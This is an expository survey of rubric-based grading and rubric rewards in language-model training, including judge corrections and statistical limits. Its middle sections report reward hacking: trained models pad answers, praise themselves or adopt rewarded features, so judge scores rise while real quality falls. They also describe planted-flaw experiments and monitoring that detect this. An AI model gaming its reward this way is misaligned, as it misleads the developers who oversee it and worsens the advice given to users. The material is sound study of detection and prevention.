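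One likely reason is that Claude could look up what the request left out. A user who reports a bug rarely lists every function that depends on the faulty one, but those functions can be found in the code. A patient's question usually comes with nothing comparable to search. Raghavendra and colleagues found that exploring the code was essential for writing specific, unambiguous criteria.

The outcome also matches the criteria unusually closely, because both the tests and most of the checklist concern whether the program does what the request describes. A strong model can often determine this by reading the repair. In JudgmentBench, the criteria awarded points for particular content, while the intended differences in quality included depth and nuance.

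The tests are incomplete too. Some repairs passed them but scored below 0.7 on the checklist. In a sample of these cases, GPT-5 classified 54% of the failed criteria as useful, for example because they caught a repair that missed the cause of the bug, and 46% as unhelpful, often because they demanded one particular solution. GPT-5 had also applied the checklist, so programmers would need to confirm these classifications before anyone relied on them.

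Raghavendra and colleagues used the scores to choose among finished repairs. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 repairs can favor a bad one that happens to exploit a weakness in the checklist. Training a model on the scores favors such repairs much more strongly.

### From a rubric to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like those with high rewards. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used a rubric to set the reward. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. In one version, the reward was

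reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights).

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and those about avoiding a common mistake 0.9. For the fever question, the rubric might include "says when to see a doctor" as essential, "asks the child's age" as important and "avoids recommending aspirin" as a mistake to avoid. An answer that says when to see a doctor and avoids recommending aspirin, but doesn't ask the child's age, scores (1.0 + 0.9) ÷ 2.6 = 0.73. An answer that only avoids recommending aspirin scores 0.9 ÷ 2.6 = 0.35.

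The training program compares each reward with the average for the 16 answers to the same question. It then adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. The adjusted model writes new answers, and the process repeats over thousands of questions.

This makes training a harder test of a rubric than evaluation. Suppose a judge wrongly rewards any answer that ends by claiming to be complete, and one ordinary answer in 100 makes that claim. The mistake would barely change an average score, and an agreement study would probably miss it. During training, though, those answers repeatedly score higher than otherwise similar ones, so the model makes the claim more and more often, until most answers contain it. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when training raises the reward without raising the quality that the reward is meant to measure.

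### Higher scores after training

Gunjal and colleagues trained the model in several ways on HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others. In the three rubric versions shown here, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10, which generally worked better than using the formula.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating with no rubric | 23.9% |
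| Rating against a reference answer, with no rubric | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Model-written criteria did about as well as physicians' criteria when the model had a reference answer while writing them, but little better than a plain rating against the reference when it didn't. This is encouraging for using models to write criteria, although the useful information may have come largely from the reference answers and not from the model's ability to identify what matters.

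In the paper's main experiments, GPT-4o-mini supplied the rewards and also graded the trained models. A model's HealthBench score could therefore rise because it had really improved or because it had learned to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. A separate test on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, avoids this problem because the correct options are fixed. Rubric training had a small advantage on that test, with scores up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than training on ratings without a rubric.

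*RubricHub* reports a much larger improvement. Its developers used models to write criteria for about 110,000 questions and trained the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on them. The model's HealthBench score rose from 22.8 to 69.3, above the 67.2 that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.

The low starting point accounts for part of the increase. The developers began with a base model, which had not yet been trained to be a useful assistant. The official assistant version of the same model scores 46.7, which is 22.6 points below the final score. The increase also came from two stages of training. The model first learned to imitate GPT-5.1 answers that had scored well on the rubrics, which raised its score to 44.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 69.3.

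Simple criteria produced most of the gain. Reinforcement learning on its own reached 60.9 when a single model wrote the criteria without the developers' refinements. Basing the criteria on sample answers, combining lists from several models and adding harder criteria raised the score to 66.2.

HealthBench's criteria come from physicians, so the model did more than memorise its training rubrics. But both sets of rubrics give points for including things, so a model can learn to mention more of what a rubric might contain without giving better advice. *RubricHub* left negative criteria out of training because including them lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. The paper attributes the lower score to the grader's low accuracy on these criteria. In training, an extra sentence could therefore earn points and was penalised only if the answer became extremely long.

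Some of *RubricHub*'s other results are easier to trust. On IFBench, where a program can check whether a model followed instructions, the trained model scored 51.4, compared with 28.2 for the official assistant. On GPQA-Diamond, it scored 58.5, compared with 51.1. But the developers ran reinforcement learning separately for each subject, so these scores come from different versions of the model than the one that scored 69.3 on HealthBench. The results show that rubric training can produce real gains, but not whether the medical version gives better medical advice.

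### Whether the gain is visible without the rubric

A person who has never seen the rubric could compare answers from before and after training. *RubricHub* instead had people and models apply 940 criteria, and the larger models agreed well with the people (kappa of 0.74 to 0.80). This agreement supports the grader's verdicts on those criteria, but it doesn't show that a patient or doctor would prefer the trained model's answers.

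*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) comes closer. It describes a research agent trained on model-written rubrics that are based on evidence. In a blind comparison of 30 pairs of reports, each judged by three people, evaluators preferred the agent's reports to those of DR Tulu-8B on all three dimensions they rated, most clearly on factual support. DR Tulu-8B was also trained on rubrics, as *DR Tulu* (2025) describes. The result suggests that one kind of rubric training produced better reports than another, but it doesn't show whether either model improved throughout its training.

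Two studies compared trained models with their starting points, using model judges without a rubric, and the results were bad. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on medical consultations raised a measure of coverage by five points and lowered a measure of appropriateness by 28, to less than half its original level. This happened at both model sizes and in every repeat of the training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judging blind, chose the untrained model's answer in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna chose it in nearly all.

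The study attributes the decline to adding up points. In the fever example, training might produce an answer that lists every possible warning sign, several medicines and advice for three age groups. Each addition may satisfy a criterion, so without an effective penalty for clutter, the total will keep rising while the parent has more and more trouble finding the part that applies.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this problem from mistakes by the judge. A weak judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, which a stronger judge can correct. But strong judges still preferred the trained model when they applied the rubric, while similar judges comparing the answers without it preferred the original. Using a stronger judge for the rubric reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. The remaining loss was in qualities the rubric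 left out, such as relevance and conciseness.

These findings depend on model judges, which have their own biases. DeepSeek and GPT both found a decline in the consultation study, but their verdicts differed so much that its size is uncertain. People could settle the question by comparing answers from several stages of one training run without using the rubric. No published study appears to have done this. Such a study would need to control for length, since reversing the lengths in JudgmentBench changed which answers attorneys preferred.

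### Planting a flaw in the judge

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly what is wrong with the judge or when the model begins to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a known flaw. Their system, CHERRL, calculates

training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus,

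where the bonus is 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and 0 if it doesn't. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself and a particular format. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each bonus on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. The training reward kept climbing while the ordinary score levelled off or fell. In the other two runs, the feature may have been too rare for the model to discover in the time available.

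The damage carried over to benchmarks. Training on HealthBench raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus but lowered it to 36.1 with the self-praise bonus. In training on VerInstruct, the same bonus lowered the model's IFBench score from 31.7 to 23.7. The damage didn't show up on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a model compares answers. There, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the model trained without a bonus scored 8.5.

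Hacking began as early as step 68 in one run and as late as step 478 in another, so a short trial run can end before hacking starts. It tended to begin earlier when the rewarded feature was already more common in good answers than in bad ones. Training for better answers then makes the feature more common too, which gives the model more chances to receive the bonus. This explanation is tentative because there were only six runs.

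A bonus of 0.5 is also very large for a score that runs from 0 to 1, and real biases are probably weaker and harder to separate from one another. The ordinary score comes from a model judge, so it can't reveal that judge's existing biases.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a way to watch for hacking that doesn't require a planted flaw. Every 20 training steps, the current model answers a separate set of questions, and both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the answers. If the training judge increasingly marks criteria as met when the stronger judge disagrees, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge. But both judges use the same criteria, so this check would miss a model that meets every criterion in a long, confusing answer. Occasionally comparing answers without the rubric would help catch such cases.

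### Changing the criteria during training

Developers can revise a rubric when training exposes a gap in it. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a study of a job-search system, describes a model trained on an early rubric that had no penalty for copying a user's profile word for word. Under a revised rubric that penalised copying, an independent judge gave this model −0.65 and another model in the same test 0.69. The revised rubric caught a fault that the developers already knew about, so the result does not show whether it would catch faults they had not yet noticed.

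*DR Tulu* revises the grading criteria during training, as the model learns. A small experiment in the paper shows why a fixed list can be inadequate. The researchers trained a model repeatedly on a single request, for a comprehensive survey of retrieval-augmented generation (a method in which a model looks up documents before it answers). The only initial criterion was that the answer should mention the first paper to propose the method. One sentence could earn full marks, so the reward would not favour a survey over that sentence. One run kept this criterion, and another let the rubric change.

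The experiment used one request and a deliberately poor rubric, so it can illustrate the problem but can't establish that evolving criteria restore validity. Better results for a system with evolving criteria wouldn't establish this on their own either if the judge scored the final answers on similar criteria.

*Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. This makes it harder for the model to tailor answers to one list, but it can't penalise clutter if none of the original criteria do. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair rubrics before training begins, which could remove some gaps that a model could otherwise exploit.

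Revision is most likely to help when it brings in new information, such as the nurse's discovery that a long list had hidden an urgent warning. A model revising its own criteria may also notice the clutter, but it may approve of the long answer for the same reason it omitted the relevant criterion. The model being trained on the revised criteria would then learn to exploit the remaining gaps, which the revising model can't detect.

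To find out whether a revised rubric restores validity or only delays reward hacking, researchers would need to continue training well past the point where the old rubric failed. They would also need to measure an outcome that neither rubric contains, such as performance on hidden tests for code or clinicians' blind comparisons of medical advice. If the reward and the outcome rise together for the rest of the run, the revision has worked at least that far, but if the outcome starts to fall again a few hundred steps later, the revision has only delayed the hacking.

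## Formal results on fixed criteria and on correcting a judge with human labels

A finite list of criteria will leave something out, however often developers revise it. *CARMO* (Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues, 2024) proves a precise version of this claim. Separate statistical work shows how far a small set of human grades can correct a model judge's errors.

### A quality that a fixed rubric cannot detect

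In the theorem, each criterion assigns a number to every possible pair of question and answer, such as 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". A rubric score is a weighted sum of these numbers, perhaps with a constant added. The theorem shows that for any finite list of criteria used on all questions, there is some true quality function that has zero correlation with every such sum. Whatever the weights, the rubric predicts this quality no better than guessing its average every time.

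To prove this, Gupta and colleagues subtract each criterion's average, which leaves its covariances unchanged, and treat the criteria as vectors. Two vectors are perpendicular if their covariance is zero. A list of n criteria spans at most n dimensions. If there are enough different answers, the space of possible quality functions has more than n dimensions, so at least one direction is perpendicular to every criterion. A quality function in that direction is uncorrelated with each criterion, and therefore with any weighted sum of them.

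Two criteria from the fever example show how this can happen. Suppose the four kinds of answer below are equally common.

| Says when to see a doctor | Asks the child's age | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| No | No | 10 |

Answers that say when to see a doctor have an average quality of 5, and so do answers that don't. The same is true of answers that ask the child's age and answers that don't, so no weighting of the two criteria can predict quality. A rule that checked whether the two verdicts match would predict it perfectly. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only weighted sums. No parent would judge answers this way, though.

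A more realistic gap appears when two answers get the same verdicts but differ in quality. If both include advice on when to see a doctor and a question about the child's age, any formula based on those verdicts gives them the same score, even if the urgent warning comes twelfth in one answer.

The theorem is a worst-case result, because the quality function is chosen after the list is fixed. It doesn't show that this function resembles anything people care about, or that typical rubrics fail. The proof also applies to scores that don't come from a rubric. Five physicians' overall ratings, for example, are also a finite set of functions, so some quality exists that all five would miss completely. Gupta and colleagues say they intend their theorems as insight into how such methods can fail, not as a refutation of how they perform in practice. Chen, Han and colleagues make a stronger claim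 in their survey, where they say the work showed that fixed rubrics "struggle to approximate complex reward functions".

According to another theorem in the paper, n relevant criteria always predict quality better than n criteria of which some are irrelevant. Its assumptions don't guarantee this, because "relevant" requires only a minimum covariance with quality. Two independent criteria that each have a correlation of 0.3 with quality explain only 18% of its variation, while one criterion with a correlation of 0.9 explains 81%, even when paired with a useless one. Similarly, Sun and colleagues found that their top criterion alone did almost as well as all six.

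### Writing new criteria for every question

*CARMO* has a model write new criteria for each question. The theorem assumes one list for all questions, so it does not directly cover instance-specific rubrics, where the total number of criteria grows with the number of questions. But the list for any single question is still fixed and finite, so the same proof applies to the possible answers to that question.

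Gupta and colleagues offer only an informal conjecture that adaptive criteria avoid the problem. Their argument assumes that the system will find a criterion related to the new quality, but the mathematics does not specify how to find one. The judges in RubricBench wrote new criteria for every request and still often missed the one that determined which of the two responses was better.

Instance-specific criteria are also harder to check because each needs its own human verdicts, whereas verdicts on a shared criterion, such as one of HealthBench's 34, cover many conversations. They also make scores harder to compare across questions, since an answer that scores 0.6 on a demanding list of criteria may be better than one that scores 0.8 on an easy list.

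### Correcting a judge's average

Errors in applying the criteria are easier to deal with. Suppose a developer wants to know the average score that people would give a model's answers. If Y is the people's score for an answer and J is the judge's, then for any judge, however bad,

average of Y = average of J − average of (J − Y).

The judge can cheaply grade thousands of answers to estimate the first term on the right. The second term is the judge's average error, which people can estimate by grading a random sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) developed this idea into a general method for using machine predictions in statistics. For a simple average, the method is the same as the difference estimator that survey statisticians already used.

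Suppose the judge gives 10,000 answers an average score of 0.70. People grade a random 200 of them and give an average of 0.62, while the judge's average on the same 200 is 0.71. The judge's scores are therefore too high by an estimated 0.71 − 0.62 = 0.09, so the corrected average for all 10,000 answers is 0.70 − 0.09 = 0.61.

Nearly all of the correction comes from the human grades, which gave 0.62 by themselves. The judge's scores suggest that the 200 answers were slightly better than the rest, and this accounts for the last 0.01. The judge also narrows the margin of error, which for a 95% confidence interval is

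1.96 × √(variance of (J − Y) ÷ 200 + variance of J ÷ 10,000).

If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and their correlation is 0.7, the margin is about ±0.027, compared with ±0.035 from the human grades alone.

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the method's estimate stays valid even when the judge's predictions are poor, although poor predictions don't make it more precise. The human sample has to meet stricter conditions than the judge does.

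The answers that people grade must be sampled at random, or at least with known probabilities. Reviewers often prefer to grade the answers that look doubtful, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulates this habit as a realistic case. Suppose the judge's average score is 0.70, and it overrates doubtful answers by 0.20 and all others by 0.05. If a fifth of the answers are doubtful, its average error is 0.08, so the correct figure is 0.62. A team that graded only doubtful answers would subtract 0.20 and report 0.50. The team could still grade doubtful answers at a higher rate than the others if it gave each one proportionally less weight.

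The judge must also be independent of the sample used to correct it. If that sample is 200 answers and a team rewords the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with people on them, the judge's error on those answers will be unusually small, and the correction will be too small for the other answers. The team needs a fresh sample for the correction.

Each model also needs its own correction, because the judge's error can differ between models. A judge that favours its own answers might need a correction of 0.12 on those and 0.05 on another model's. Correcting the average does not fix individual verdicts. Subtracting 0.09 from every reward in training, for example, would change nothing, because only the differences between rewards matter.

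Other corrections model the judge's errors directly. Suppose a judge marks a criterion as met in 95% of cases where it is met and in 30% of cases where it isn't. If the judge says "met" for 70% of all answers, the share that actually meets the criterion is (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (0.95 − 0.30) = 0.615. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses these two rates in its estimate, and one version lets them vary between kinds of output.

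Removing a suspected bias, such as a preference for long answers, is riskier without knowing how length relates to quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) simulated this kind of correction for picking the best few candidates from a pool. In the main simulation, the correction did more harm than good when the correlation between the suspect feature and true quality exceeded 0.50. Under other settings, this threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60. In JudgmentBench, where the better answers were nearly always longer, correcting for length could remove much of the real difference in quality from the scores.

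### How many human grades the judge saves

If the judge is poor, J − Y varies more than Y does, so subtracting the judge's full error makes the corrected average less precise than the human average alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by taking a weighted average of the corrected and human averages and choosing the weight from the data. In the example above, the best weight on the corrected average is about 0.69, which gives an estimate of 0.613.

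When the judge's scores are weighted to minimize variance and far outnumber the human grades, the variance of the estimate is (1 − r²) times that of the human average, where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades. The estimate is therefore as precise as an average of 1/(1 − r²) times as many human grades.

| Correlation r | Gain, 1/(1 − r²) | What 200 human grades are worth | The same without choosing a weight |
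|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 392 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 1,053 | 1,000 |

The last column assumes that the judge's scores and people's scores have the same variance. At a correlation of 0.5, the simple correction is no better than ignoring the judge, and at lower correlations it is worse.

All these figures assume a random sample, an independent judge and human grades that are treated as correct. They also assume that the correlation holds among the answers of the model being evaluated. A correlation calculated over several models can be much higher, because it also reflects the judge's ability to tell strong models from weak ones. HelpBench's overall correlation of 0.85 would correspond to a gain of 3.6 only if it held within each model's answers.

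### The limit of half the labels

A judge that agrees closely with people can still need correction. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge that agrees with the truth 95% of the time can still be wrong about a model's average by five points in either direction. If it overrates one model by five points and underrates another by five, it can reverse the order of two models almost ten points apart.

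A judge can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose the judge's own answers serve as the answer key for 100 two-option questions, and 80 of those answers are correct. Model A gets the same 80 questions right and five more, while model B gets the same 80 right and ten more. With only two options, A and the judge give the same answer whenever both are wrong, so A matches the judge on 80 + 15 = 95 questions. B matches it on 80 + 10 = 90. The better model scores lower because the judge marks its additional correct answers as mistakes.

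Llama-3-70B answered 79% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but grading models against its answers badly scrambled the ranking of the top ten. An artificial answer key that was only 60% correct, with random errors, preserved the ranking almost perfectly. So the pattern of a judge's mistakes can matter more than their number.

Correcting the judge with human labels removes this bias, but Dorner and colleagues prove a limit on how many labels the judge can save. They consider right-or-wrong scores and a judge that grades correctly at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the model under evaluation answers correctly. Then r² cannot exceed 0.5 and the gain cannot exceed 2, so the judge saves at most half the human labels, no matter how many answers it grades. They also prove that no other unbiased method using the same kind of random sample can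 do better.

For example, suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and a judge grades 90 of those 100 answers correctly. The judge then makes 10 mistakes, as many as there are wrong answers.

| The judge's ten mistakes | r² | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all ten wrong answers, so it passes everything | 0 | 1.00 |
| Passes five wrong answers and fails five right ones | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Catches all ten wrong answers but also fails ten right ones | 0.44 | 1.80 |

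All three judges have 90% agreement. Even the best of them marks one correct answer as wrong for every wrong answer it catches, so people still have to check how many of the answers it flags are actually wrong. If the model instead gets right everything the judge would, plus some questions the judge would get wrong, the maximum gain is only 1.125, which saves about 11% of the human labels.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that experts had compared, the gain stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Having the judge give a probability instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the gain, but not above 2 for the strongest models. Dorner and colleagues also report that earlier trials of such corrections rarely found gains above 1.5. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the proof doesn't depend on the choice of models.

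For a rubric, the condition compares how often the judge agrees with people on a criterion to how often answers meet that criterion. If the judge agrees with experts on 85% of verdicts and a model meets the criterion 62% of the time, the condition fails and the limit doesn't apply, though a gain above 2 still isn't guaranteed. With the same judge, the condition holds if the model meets the criterion 95% of the time. By symmetry, it also holds for a criterion that only 5% of answers meet, such as "recommends a dangerous dose". The limit therefore applies mainly to rare failures, which are often the ones a developer most needs to count.

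Dorner and colleagues point out that larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum gain rises to 4. A good rubric can make checking much easier, since a judge needs little medical knowledge to check for a dose that a physician has written into the criterion. If a model also writes the criteria, it has to supply the correct dose itself, and the advantage may disappear.

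### Deciding whether a judge may replace a human grader

A corrected average still needs human grades for every model. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for whether developers can stop collecting human grades and use the judge alone. The test needs at least three human graders and roughly 50 to 100 answers.

The test leaves out one grader at a time and compares how well that grader and the judge agree with the remaining graders. Suppose physicians A and B mark a criterion as met, physician C marks it as not met, and the judge marks it as met. With C left out, the judge agrees with A and B while C agrees with neither, so the judge wins. With A left out, the judge and A both agree with B and disagree with C, so they tie, which counts as a success for both.

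Over all the answers, the test calculates how often the judge did at least as well as the grader who was left out, and how often that grader did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats a grader if

judge's share > grader's share − ε

by a statistically significant margin, after a correction for testing several graders. The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled graders and 0.1 for crowd workers. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the graders.

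The allowance makes a large difference. Suppose the judge is strictly closer to the others than C on 10 of 100 answers, C is strictly closer on 15, and they tie on 75. The judge's share is 85% and C's is 90%. With ε at 0.2, the test counts the judge as significantly better than C, although it did worse. Passing therefore means the judge is good enough for its price, which is a reasonable standard for sorting customer reviews but may not be for medical advice.

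The basic test can also pass a useless judge when one verdict is rare. Suppose three experts all mark a criterion as met on the same 95 of 100 answers. A judge that always marks it as met ties with each expert on 95% of the answers. Ties count toward the required 80%, so the judge counts as beating all three experts even though it misses all five failures. Judges in the Rwandan study behaved much like this on demographic bias. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced verdicts, which rubric criteria will often need.

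They tried the test on ten datasets with six models. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompt. Without examples in the prompt, no model passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval's news summaries. With four graded examples, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro passed on SummEval. Within the dataset of skin-lesion pictures, the models passed on questions about colour but struggled with shape, so a developer should run the test separately for each criterion.

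Disagreement among experts makes a judge less likely to pass this test, because inconsistent graders make it harder to establish who agrees better with them. In simple agreement studies, the same disagreement can make a judge look better than it is. Calderon and colleagues regard the lower chance of passing as a useful warning that the instructions may be unclear or the question a matter of taste.

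The original test suits studies in which the same people grade all the answers, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a few human grades for each answer, replaces one with the judge's grade, and checks whether agreement among the grades falls by more than an allowed amount. About 100 answers are often enough. Model judges passed in about half of its real-data cases.

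Both tests measure a judge by its agreement with human graders, so neither can show that the graders are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge for yes-or-no verdicts always gives the majority's verdict. If most of the graders overlook the same problem, a judge that also overlooks it will do better than one that notices it.

### Why the criteria need other evidence

The difference between a judge's score and an answer's real quality has two parts:

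judge's score − quality = (judge's score − people's score under the rubric) + (people's score under the rubric − quality).

When people grade from the same list as the judge, their grades can correct only the first part. A larger sample makes that correction more precise but leaves the second part unchanged. For example, physicians applying the chest-pain rubric with the Brazilian emergency number would have withheld the same points as the judge. The estimated error would have been zero, so the correction would not have changed the misleading score.

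The same formula can correct for both parts if people rate the sample without the rubric. Suppose that in the earlier example, clinicians who had never seen the rubric gave the 200 answers an average of 0.52 on the same scale. The corrected average would be 0.70 − (0.71 − 0.52) = 0.51, compared with 0.61 when people used the rubric. The further drop of 0.10 is how much the rubric, even correctly applied, overrates these answers relative to the clinicians' ratings.

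The judge will probably save fewer human grades in this case, because its scores follow the rubric and the clinicians' ratings might not. At a correlation of 0.3, the gain is only 1.10. If the rubric misses the relevant quality completely, as in the theorem in *CARMO*, the correlation is zero and the gain is 1, so the judge's 10,000 scores add no information to the clinicians' ratings.

A corrected average score doesn't show which criteria in the rubric are mistaken or which are missing. To find them, someone has to read the answers on which the rubric and the outside evidence disagree most, such as high-scoring answers that clinicians rejected. The revised rubric then needs testing on new answers, because the revision was based on the old ones. Where an independent outcome exists, such as whether code passes hidden tests, it can replace the clinicians' ratings.
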